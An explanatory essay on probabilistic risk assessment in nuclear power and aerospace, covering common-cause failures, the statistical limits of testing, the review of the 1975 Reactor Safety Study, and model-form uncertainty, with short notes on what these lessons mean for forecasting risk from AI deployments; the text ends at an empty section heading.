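# Trusting risk models of AI deployments before field data exists: what nuclear and aerospace risk assessment shows

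## What a risk model calculates and why counting failures cannot check it

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will have a serious accident and how much harm the accident will do. Engineers developed it for nuclear power plants, beginning with the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and NASA now relies on it for decisions about new spacecraft. Outside the United States, nuclear engineers usually call it probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). Engineers use it mainly for accidents too rare to have left a useful record.

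Developers of advanced AI have a version of the same problem. For some of the harms that worry them most, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with an AI model's help, there is no record of past cases, and developers must decide whether to release a model before one exists. In MIRI's 2025 opinion piece *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor wrote that safety engineers usually have years or decades of historical data, while AI labs have benchmarks. Nuclear power and spaceflight also started with little data, but after decades of near misses and accidents, engineers could compare some of the early risk estimates with what happened.

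A PRA answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The wording goes back to a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gives their definition as a set of triplets (S, L, X), where S is a scenario, L its likelihood and X its consequence. Many practitioners multiply likelihood by consequence and add up the products, which makes the result easy to compare with a numerical limit. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), points out that this loses information, because a frequent small accident and a rare enormous one can have the same product. The guide treats the list of scenarios as a result in its own right.

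### A small example

Suppose a reactor's cooling pumps run on electricity from the grid. If the grid connection fails, two diesel generators should start. If they don't, batteries power essential equipment for some hours while the crew tries to restore the connection.

An event tree shows what may happen after the first fault, with a branch at each point where a safeguard either works or fails. Here the first fault is the loss of grid power, for which Siu and colleagues use an example frequency of 0.05 a year. At that frequency, losses come 20 years apart on average, though not at regular intervals. The other numbers below are invented, including the 20 percent of cases in which the crew fails to restore the grid in time.

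The probability that backup power fails comes from a fault tree, which works back from a failure to the combinations of events that cause it. Backup power fails if generators A and B both fail on their own, or if bad fuel in their shared tank stops them together. If each generator has a 0.02 chance of failing on its own, both do so with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. If the probability of bad fuel is 0.001, the total is 0.0014 (the overlap is negligible), which goes into the event tree as the probability that backup power fails.

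| Path after the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Generators supply power | 0.05 × 0.9986 | 0.0499 |
| Generators fail, crew restores the grid in time | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.8 | 0.000056 |
| Generators fail, crew does not restore the grid in time | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.2 | 0.000014 |

The last row gives the frequency of an accident that damages the reactor core, 14 per million years of operation. A full PRA contains thousands of paths to core damage. The sum of their frequencies is the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year.

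Bad fuel in the shared tank accounts for five-sevenths of the result, even though it is twenty times less likely than the failure of a given generator. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 is correct only if the failure of one generator does not change the probability that the other fails. Paté-Cornell (2025) gives the general rule in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that the probability of A and B together equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. In the example, once one generator has failed, the probability that the other has failed too is about 0.07, more than three times its ordinary value.

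### Why testing does not reach rare failures

Running reactors and counting no accidents would hardly show whether the figure of 14 per million is a good estimate. If the figure is right, a hundred identical reactors running for 40 years would have about a 95 percent chance of no accident of this kind. They would still have a better than even chance of none if the true frequency were ten times higher.

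The length of a failure-free record limits how low a failure rate it can support. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The value of p that makes this chance 5 percent is a 95 percent upper bound, because any larger p would make such a record even less likely. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim that p is no more than 1 percent, and three thousand support 0.1 percent. To support a claim of one failure per billion hours, a tester needs about three billion failure-free hours, which is some 340,000 years for a single machine or 340 years for a thousand machines in parallel. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, observe that one successful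 launch proves only that the reliability is not zero.

The requirement commonly quoted for critical equipment on civil aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating for 30 years would still have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. As computers took over flight control, engineers had to ask how anyone could show that software met this requirement. Two papers published in 1993 gave the classic answer that nobody could show it.

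*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) calculates how long it would take to see a failure in testing. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with ten thousand copies. Budgets rarely allow more than ten copies, according to the paper. It also examines alternatives, including tracking how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and projecting the trend forward. The paper applies this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six recorded stages of debugging. By that projection, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

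Testing is feasible for software that rarely receives input, because their calculation depends on the number of inputs. If software receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing is enough to reach the same standard. Flight-control software receives at least ten inputs every second, so testing it to that standard would take too long.

Another way around the problem is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If the versions fail independently, their small failure probabilities multiply into a tiny one, as with the generators. But feasible tests can't establish that independence. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the system's failure rate would be about 3 in 10 billion per hour. If two versions actually failed together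 once in 10 million hours, a test lasting a hundred years would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers' estimate would be about 300 times too low.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it on evidence. For an observer who starts out ignorant, the probability of surviving a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t + t₀). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a thousand hours without failure give even odds of surviving another thousand, and even odds of surviving another billion require a billion failure-free hours of testing. A stronger prior belief would help, but the observer needs grounds for it. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who wants even odds of surviving a million hours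 after a thousand hours of testing must essentially believe before the test that the system will survive that long.

A development method's good track record is not enough to justify such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini treated each past project that used the method as a trial. After n successes in n projects, an observer who started with no prior knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten leave a one in twelve chance that the eleventh product falls short. Combining a good track record with failure-free tests raises confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. They concluded that "no solution exists, at present" for validating ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software.

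In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheaper computing now lets testers simulate enormous numbers of demands. But the test environment may not resemble real use, and the program that marks each answer right or wrong may itself be untrustworthy. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from the earlier paper, because what can be shown depends on the system, the evidence, and how much confidence the claim needs.

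### What can be wrong with the model

Validation means testing whether a model's outputs match the part of the world it describes. Siu and colleagues concede that accidents in a PRA are generally too rare for validation against accident statistics. They base their confidence on indirect support from data on the model's components, reviews by other analysts, and programmes that study inspections and near misses. Component data are the easiest to defend because pumps and valves fail often enough to count. NRC studies found that operating records generally agreed with the component figures in earlier PRAs.

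Even good component data have a validation range, the conditions under which someone has compared the model with observations. For instance, records of pumps starting normally in a cool room do not cover the same pumps after the room's cooling has failed, which may happen during an accident. Software has the same limitation. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another.

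In guidance issued in 2017, the NRC sorts gaps in knowledge about a PRA into three kinds. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers put into a model whose structure the analyst takes as given. The 0.02 for a diesel generator is an example if it comes from a handful of failures in a few hundred starts. Model-form uncertainty (the NRC's term is "model uncertainty") is doubt about whether the structure is right, including the dependencies it assumes. For example, analysts may not know whether an emergency needs one working pump or two, and the answer changes the structure of the fault tree. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the model leaves out ways the system can fail. US analysts, for example, began studying accidents during reactor shutdown after a French study found that under some conditions these could be about as frequent as accidents at full power.

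Some omissions are deliberate, because no method exists or the analyst judges the contribution small. Others are failures that nobody has thought of. Youngblood and Dezfuli imagine estimating road deaths without statistics, by listing every way drivers can crash. The list would probably miss a good deal, especially if its author had little experience of driving, and a PRA of a new spacecraft is the same kind of list.

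Of the kinds of uncertainty, analysts handle parameter uncertainty best, usually with Monte Carlo sampling. They replace each input number with a probability distribution that expresses how unsure they are about it. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, calculates the accident frequency from those values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the calculated frequencies is the uncertainty in the result.

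The bad-fuel path in the example has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2, or 10 per million years. Suppose the analyst is 90 percent sure that the first and last numbers are each correct to within a factor of two, and the middle one to within a factor of five. With lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), the resulting frequency has a median of 10 per million years and a 90 percent chance of lying between about 1.5 and 66. The mean is about 19, well above the median, because the high values pull it up. The difference matters because NRC guidelines compare the mean with their limits.

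If the figures for both generators come from the same records, an error in those records affects both, so the computer must draw one value and use it for both generators. With a factor-of-five uncertainty, the average probability of a double failure is about 2.6 times as high with a shared draw as with separate draws. Most PRA software can use shared draws.

But all of the thousands of runs use the same trees. If the analyst had forgotten the shared fuel tank, the total in the example would have been 4 per million instead of 14, and the samples would have scattered around 4. A million more runs would smooth the curve without correcting or revealing the omission. An analyst who suspects a structural error can build the rival model and compare results, and can put a cautious upper estimate on the risk from a known omission. According to the NRC, analysts usually choose one structure and test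 how much the result changes under other assumptions. They seldom assign probabilities to several structures and sample among them. For failures nobody has imagined, regulators rely on safety margins.

### Two kinds of AI simulation

AI developers and researchers have begun to build two kinds of forecast. In a deployment simulation, such as OpenAI's, a developer replays recorded user conversations through an unreleased model and counts how often it misbehaves. The method targets misbehaviour that is frequent enough to count, so the developer can compare the forecast with the real rate soon after release. The 3/n bound still applies. If a million replayed conversations contain no instance of some failure, the true rate could still be three per million, or 300 failures a day for a service that handles a hundred million conversations a day. A scenario risk model, such as those of the research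 organisation SaferAI, deals with catastrophes. It multiplies how often attackers try something, how often they succeed and how much harm follows, and estimates the uplift, which is how much using AI increases any of these. A test of what the AI can do supplies only part of this information, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) stresses that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not estimates of risk. It also finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect dependencies between events, which is the mistake in the shared fuel tank example.

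### How much trust each use needs

Whether a risk model is good enough depends on its use, and finding weaknesses is the least demanding one. An analyst who notices the shared tank while drawing the fault tree has learned something useful even if the 0.001 is badly off, because an engineer can inspect the tank. PRA has a good record of finding weaknesses. Early studies drew attention to blackouts in which a plant loses both the grid and its generators, and their findings led to a 1988 US rule requiring every plant to withstand such a blackout for a specified time.

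Ranking options requires more of a model. Siu and colleagues argue that the difference between two estimates from the same model is less sensitive to many uncertainties than either estimate alone, since much of the error is common to both. This holds only if the error affects both options alike. Suppose the plant's owner can pay either for a third generator on the same tank or for a separate tank for each of the existing two. In the full model, the third generator cuts the accident frequency by 28 percent and the separate tanks cut it by 71 percent. If the model leaves out just one dependency, the fuel problem, the ranking reverses, and the third generator appears to cut the frequency by 98 percent while the separate tanks appear to have no effect.

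Comparing a model's absolute risk estimate with a limit is the hardest use to justify. If the limit is 100 core-damaging accidents per million reactor-years, the example's estimate is below it by a factor of seven, but the reactor meets the limit only if everything the model leaves out adds fewer than 86 per million. Further work on the paths already in the model cannot establish that. Youngblood and Dezfuli defend using PRA to rank the contributors to risk, but they call it too simplistic to take a risk estimate at face value and compare it with a threshold. They say the PRA figure for a new system is roughly the best that the mature design could achieve, and that reaching it requires engineers to find the unknown faults and fix them without adding others. Experience since 1993 gives little reason to be less cautious. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators'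 plight*, told a workshop that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are sufficiently improbable are often wrong.

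## What outside review found in the first reactor risk study

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number, was the first full PRA of nuclear power plants. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began the study in 1972, and the NRC took it over along with the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975. The team estimated that an American reactor would melt its core about once in 20,000 years of operation. Reactors of the type the team studied had run for only some 200 reactor-years, without melting any fuel, so nobody could check the estimate by counting accidents. The main check available was for other experts to look for mistakes in the study.

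### Why regulators wanted a number

The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. By 1970 its own accident studies were causing it trouble, as the NRC historian Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated that a hypothetical worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. A 1965 update, which the AEC did not publish, gave a worst case of perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had become larger. The AEC maintained that the probability of such accidents was around one in a million per reactor-year, but that figure came from a poll of experts.

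Attempts to calculate the probability of a major accident had gone badly. One contractor had so little operating data that it could only rule out rates above one major accident per 500 reactor-years. Another estimate, based on both judgement and failure data, was between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. AEC staff considered both useless. The manufacturer General Electric later put the chance of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the US, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

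Meanwhile a senator was asking for the unpublished update, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to justify leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental reviews. AEC leaders hoped that a study that included probabilities would reassure the public. They hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT nuclear engineer, to direct it. In May 1973, before his team had done much of the fault-tree work, he gave them a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. The draft of August 1974 put the probability of any core melt at one in 17,000, far higher than the one in a million that regulators had come to expect. This is some evidence that the team didn't simply produce the number its sponsors wanted, though the number could still be wrong.

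### How the team built the estimate

About 60 people worked on the study, which cost about $4 million. They analysed in detail Surry 1, a pressurised water reactor in Virginia, and Peach Bottom 2, a boiling water reactor in Pennsylvania. They had planned to rely on fault trees, but these were poor at describing how a plant's many safety systems affect one another during an accident, so the team used event trees to lay out thousands of possible accidents and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. The fault trees used data on component failures, operator errors and maintenance errors.

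Rasmussen's team knew that earlier estimates of this kind had usually been far too low compared with experience, so it put a lot of work into common-cause failures. It also compared its results for whole systems with measured failure rates, where any existed, and reported a close match. That was a useful check on parts of the model, but nobody had measured the failure rate of the whole plant.

The team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or 50 per million, with a stated uncertainty of a factor of five either way. For the 100 reactors that they expected to be running by about 1980, that was a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. Most of the risk came from small leaks of cooling water, disturbances that require a shutdown, and human error. The sudden large pipe break that had worried regulators most contributed less.

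The team then estimated the harm to the public from 140,000 combinations of radioactive release size, weather and population. It concluded that most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant within a year or so. The Executive Summary compared these results with everyday risks. It put the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at any of 100 reactors at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people. This comparison became the study's best-known result, and it depended on every step of the calculation being about right.

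### What the reviewers found

The AEC's own regulatory staff reviewed the draft first. In comments sent to Rasmussen, the AEC (1974) staff called the work a breakthrough and said that its estimate of core-melt frequency was probably well above the real frequency. But they objected to the treatment of earthquakes. The team had put the frequency of an earthquake stronger than a plant was designed to withstand at between one in 10,000 and one in a million per year, and the chance that it would cause a core melt at between 1 and 10 percent. It then left earthquakes out as insignificant. Multiplying the two upper figures gives one core melt in 100,000 years, a fifth of the study's total, so the team's own numbers did not clearly support the omission.

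In 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall complained about how the study's final report was being used, the NRC appointed a group of seven under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the combination of event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The stated factor of five was too small, but they did not have time to work out a better one.

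The reviewers couldn't tell whether the study's risk estimate was too high or too low, because they had found errors in both directions and had no way to compare their sizes. The study team's treatment of common-cause failures probably made the risk look too low. But the team had also made the risk look higher by borrowing cautious assumptions from regulators and giving crews no credit for improvising. During a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, for instance, the crew kept one reactor supplied with water using a pump meant for another purpose.

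The error that drew the most criticism concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter the core. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. It took the chance of one rod failing as one in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the chance of all three failing is 10⁻¹². If one rod failure in a hundred takes the others with it, the chance is 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean:

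√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of taking the midpoint between the two bounds on a logarithmic scale "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and nothing showed that the true value lay at the midpoint. The ordinary average of the bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher than the logarithmic midpoint.

This indefensible step in the calculation may have distorted the final result much less than that. NRC staff had separately estimated the failure of the whole shutdown system from 659 reactor-years of operating experience, in which one shutdown system had failed during a test. Their figure was four to five times the study's, although a single failure is weak evidence either way.

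The team also made an error in analysing the Browns Ferry fire. Four relief valves had stopped working after five and a half hours, when the compressed air that operated them ran out. An earlier failure would have been more dangerous. The team treated the time of failure as random, with an average of five and a half hours, and calculated a 63 percent chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues noted that, by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the total risk as the study concluded.

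### Why the reviewers disagreed about the total

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which US utilities fund, had commissioned its own reviews of the draft in 1975. After Lewis's report came out, EPRI published a comparison of those reviews with the report. It concluded that the study's results were most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12, though they could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four. But it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so the industry's reviewers agreed with Lewis that the study had understated its uncertainty.

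EPRI's reviewers were less independent than Lewis's group. Most of the original project staff had worked on the Reactor Safety Study, according to *Probabilistic Safety Analysis V* (Erdmann and Kelly, 1979), a progress report for EPRI. They knew the calculations well but were partly reviewing their own work. The report also describes a new analysis of the pressurised water reactor's shutdown system, which found the study's failure probability about ten times too high. For the boiling water reactor, the NRC staff's estimate had suggested that the study's figure was too low.

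Reviewers can show that a calculation is wrong, and often whether it is too high or too low. To say whether the total is too high, they must also know the size of every important error, including the accidents that the team left out, and add them up, which is about as hard as redoing the study. EPRI's factor of 12 came from such an exercise, so it was another risk estimate that needed checking. Lewis's group made a more defensible claim when it said it could not tell whether the total was too high.

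Operating experience could not confirm the study's estimate either. By the 3/n rule, 659 reactor-years without a core melt support an upper limit of about one core melt per 220 reactor-years, and the study's figure was about 90 times lower. One member of Lewis's group, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be confident of a figure so far below that limit. Some of his colleagues had a "nagging uncertainty" that an important type of accident would still turn up, while others thought that unknown accidents would at most multiply the total by a small factor.

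Reviewers had to be able to follow the calculations to do all of this work. Lewis and colleagues called the report "inscrutable" and said this had made peer review very difficult. Outside review of a risk model is of little use unless its developers record where each number came from, because reviewers have to find an assumption before they can correct it.

### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

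The NRC accepted the criticism in a policy statement dated January 18, 1979, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and said it no longer regarded the study's "numerical estimate of the overall risk of reactor accident" as reliable.

The commission did not reject the rest of the study, and it supported wider use of PRA. Its staff could use the method to compare accident types and alternative designs if they took Lewis's criticisms into account, but they could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision. They could estimate absolute failure probabilities for parts of a plant only where the data were good enough and they could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis. Anyone comparing nuclear risk with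 other risks had to mention how hard it is to be confident of estimates far below the values set by experience, a difficulty von Hippel had raised.

In a television discussion that month, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said his findings did not mean nuclear power was less safe than people had thought, only that its safety was less clear. Henry Kendall, a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that the uncertainty was so large that nobody could rule out that reactors were unsafe. The two disagreed less than they seemed to, since a wide uncertainty range includes bad possibilities as well as good ones. John Taylor of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse did not think the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement at all.

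### What Three Mile Island showed

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. The study had listed small leaks and human error among the main contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect these findings.

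The Three Mile Island accident is good evidence for the study's ranking. If the study had ranked large pipe breaks first, as many regulators would have, it would have looked much worse afterward. But this was only one accident, and the reactor was from a different manufacturer than the two reactors the team had analysed. It was also possible to reach the same conclusion without PRA. Wellock notes that General Electric had argued in the 1960s that regulators were overlooking small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents.

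The Three Mile Island accident counts somewhat against the study's estimate of how often core melts happen, although a single event fits a wide range of rates. If core melts happened once in 20,000 reactor-years, as the study estimated, the chance of seeing at least one in 659 reactor-years would be about 3 percent. At five times that rate, the top of the study's stated range, it would be about 15 percent. The accident is consistent with the study's conclusion that a core melt need not harm many people off site, because the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

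### The return to official use

The 1979 statement discouraged NRC staff from using PRA. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's short history of the episode, the inquiries that followed the Three Mile Island accident reversed this by calling for more risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing PRA as important for licensing reviews, new designs and deciding what to inspect.

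The NRC then redid the study for five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom. It published a draft of the new study, NUREG-1150, for comment in 1989, and Rasmussen sat on a special committee that reviewed it. The final version of 1990 took many of its uncertain inputs from formal panels of experts and properly analyzed fires and earthquakes at Surry and Peach Bottom. At Peach Bottom, it estimated that fires would cause core damage about 20 times per million reactor-years, more than four times the estimate for all faults that began in the plant's own equipment. The reviewers of the 1970s had been right to doubt that fires were negligible, though they could not have said how large the contribution was.

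In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC said it would increase its use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. PRA was to complement the older deterministic requirements, which a plant must meet regardless of the calculated probabilities. One such requirement is that no single component failure may disable an essential safety function. This combination is usually called risk-informed regulation.

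Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, covers changes such as testing a plant's emergency generators less often. The plant's owner must show that the plant would still comply with the regulations (or request an exemption) and would keep several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins. The owner must also estimate how much the change would raise the core damage frequency, and monitor the results afterwards. The NRC generally treats an increase of less than one per million reactor-years as very small. It will consider an increase of between one and ten per million if the plant's total is below 100 per million, and it would not normally accept a larger increase.

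The decision depends mostly on the change in risk, where errors common to the estimates before and after the change partly cancel. Total risk still matters because a plant that underestimates it may qualify for changes it should not get. The deterministic requirements limit the damage because they apply even if the PRA is wrong.

PRA plays a larger role in designing new types of reactor. Under an approach the NRC endorsed in 2020, designers use a PRA to help choose which accidents a plant must be able to withstand and which equipment needs the strictest quality standards. They plot the frequency of each accident against the radiation dose it would cause and compare the result with a target curve, much as the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed in 1967. TerraPower used this approach for its sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, and NRC staff completed their safety review of the construction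 application in December 2025. X-energy used it in its 2025 application to build four gas-cooled reactors in Texas.

These reactors have far less operating history than water-cooled ones, so their designers depend more on borrowed component data and judgement, as Rasmussen's team did. The NRC therefore also requires designers to show, without relying on the PRA alone, that the plant has enough separate layers of protection.

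## When the structure of the model is wrong

The control-rod calculation that Lewis's group criticized had two bounds, which differed by a factor of a million because one assumed that rods fail independently and the other assumed that a failed rod sometimes causes its neighbours to fail. The main difficulty was choosing between these assumptions, rather than estimating the failure rate of a single rod, and records of single rods could not show which was right. Uncertainty about a model's structure is called model-form uncertainty, and in systems with backups it is often about how much the backups depend on one another.

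### How a shared cause changes the answer

Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a maintenance crew fitting the same wrong part. Both pumps then fail together about once in 1,000 demands, although each pump is as reliable as before.

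Engineers calculate this with the beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s. It splits the failure probability of one component, Q, into a shared part βQ and an independent part (1 − β)Q. For two pumps:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081, so the shared cause accounts for more than 90% of the joint failures.

The choice of model also affects what the plant's owner should do. If failures are independent, adding a third pump cuts the probability of losing all the pumps by a factor of 100. In the beta-factor model, it cuts that probability by only 7 percent, because the shared cause disables the third pump too. The owner would do better to buy a pump of a different design or have a different crew maintain it.

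The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component, which is reasonable for two pumps but pessimistic for four. The Multiple Greek Letter model therefore adds fractions: γ is the chance that a shared failure of at least two components extends to a third, and δ is the chance that a shared failure of at least three extends to a fourth. One cause then disables all four pumps with probability βγδQ. If γ and δ are both one half, four pumps fail together about once in 4,000 demands. With the same failure rate for a single pump, the beta-factor model gives once in 1,000, and assuming independence gives once in 100 million.

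Analysts need records of joint failures to estimate these fractions, but such records are scarce. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) pools reports from several countries because one country's reactors have too few joint failures for a full evaluation, according to NEA's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*. But pooled figures may not fit a particular plant, and a new reactor design has no failure records of its own.

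One response is to calculate the dependence from its physical causes. *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) simulated cracks growing in a brass coupling in the oil system of two emergency diesel generators. The simulation covered 40 years in twelve-hour steps and included inspections and repairs. On average, about 0.23 percent of the simulated failure events disabled both generators. The industry figure, which covers generator failures of all kinds, is 1.38 percent.

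The simulated mechanism accounted for only one of the 52 generator failures in the database, so this gap does not show that the industry figure is too high. When Bui and colleagues replaced the industry figure for that one failure, the overall estimate fell by 1.6 percent. Fifty-two failures are also too few to distinguish between the two figures. A record of that size would contain no double failure about half the time if the industry figure were right, and nearly 90 percent of the time if the lower figure were right. The simulation was more useful for finding the cause of the dependence. Its result was most sensitive to how often crews made an imperfect repair.

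### The Ispra benchmark exercises

Analysts who make different modelling choices can reach different risk estimates for the same plant. In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, studied this by giving several teams the same problem. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarised four such exercises, on systems reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and accident sequences. The organisers wanted to measure the uncertainties in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and eventually to agree on standard procedures.

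*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes the common-cause exercise, in which ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in West Germany. This system supplies cooling water when the main supply fails. Each team had to identify, model and quantify the dependent failures, and the teams then compared and discussed their results. The exercise on human error was larger, with fifteen teams from eleven countries, according to Poucet's *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (1988).

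Since every team studied the same plant, differences between their answers had to come from what they included, how they modelled it and which data they used. The four-pump example shows how much the modelling alone can change the answer. A competent analyst would reject complete independence, but the beta-factor and Multiple Greek Letter results still differ by a factor of four. Lowering γ and δ from 0.5 to 0.2 widens the gap to a factor of about 24, and an analyst with only a record of single-pump failures would have no reason to prefer one value to the other.

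A contractor's report on the exercise, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), warned that applying data on joint failures to a system with a different number of backups can lead to two kinds of error, both of which give extremely pessimistic results. Taking β from pairs of pumps and applying it unchanged to a set of four would have this effect, because some of the causes that disabled both pumps in a pair would have spared a third or fourth.

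A benchmark of this kind can reveal disagreement, but it cannot show that any team's estimate is right. If two estimates differ by a factor of 20, at least one is wrong by a factor of more than four. Even when ten teams agree, they may all have left out the same failure, especially if they learned from the same textbooks. The spread between teams is therefore best read as a lower limit on model-form uncertainty. *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* describes the ASSURANCE project, in which European researchers later used the same design for chemical plants.

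### Running the model again with different assumptions

Analysts usually handle a doubtful assumption with a sensitivity run, in which they change the assumption and recalculate the result. Under NUREG-1855, the NRC's 2017 guidance on uncertainty in PRA, the analyst lists the doubtful assumptions in the model, picks out those that bear on the decision at hand, and tests which of them could change it. The NRC calls the ones that could change the decision key sources of uncertainty.

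Suppose the plant needs its two pumps once every 20 years on average, and the core is damaged whenever both fail. The limit is 100 such accidents per million years.

| Share of pump failures with a common cause | Probability that both fail | Accidents per million years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 5 |
| 5% | 0.00059 | 30 |
| 10% | 0.00108 | 54 |
| 20% | 0.00206 | 103 |

The exact share doesn't matter for this decision if the analyst can show that it is no more than 10 percent, but it does if 20 percent is credible. Reinert (2005) argued in an MIT thesis, *Including model uncertainty in risk-informed decision-making*, that model uncertainties can significantly affect decisions about changes to a plant's licence, and proposed a method for finding the events in a PRA where they matter.

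A sensitivity run does not show how likely each alternative is, and somebody has to choose the alternatives. The NRC counts an approach as credible if it has a technical basis that the relevant specialists would broadly accept. This rule excludes frivolous alternatives, but also any failure the specialists have not yet recognised.

Analysts don't need to test alternatives to a consensus model, which the NRC defines as a model that has a published, peer-reviewed basis and that an appropriate group has widely adopted. Examples include the Multiple Greek Letter model and the alpha-factor model, which uses the fraction of failure events that involve two, three or more components. Under the guidance, analysts can use either and can expect similar results. Skipping the alternatives saves work, but both models usually draw on the same event records, so their agreement is little evidence that those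 records fit the plant.

When an analyst knows what a model omits, they can do a bounding analysis. For example, if the model leaves out fires in a particular room, the analyst can assume that nobody puts out any fire there and that every fire destroys all the equipment in the room. If the resulting risk is still negligible, a detailed fire model is unnecessary. However, the NRC warns that such pessimistic assumptions exaggerate some risks and can hide others, so the results are a poor basis for ranking risks.

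Some accident paths require several operator errors, and treating the errors as independent can make such a path look almost impossible. The NRC guidance also suggests a minimum combined probability of one in 100,000 for these errors when analysts decide which paths to leave out. To use a lower value, analysts must examine the dependence between the errors in detail. The minimum allows for shared causes of error that the model omits, such as an operator having a medical problem.

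Analysts also have a motive to stop looking too early. Youngblood and Dezfuli observe that modelling effort tends to fall once the answer seems good enough to make the case for safety. An error that makes a plant look dangerous is therefore more likely to attract further work than one that makes it look safe. They list lower estimates of common-cause failure among the few ways to reduce a calculated risk. They recommend being sceptical of extremely low failure probabilities and presuming that their uncertainties are large.

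### Weighting or correcting the models

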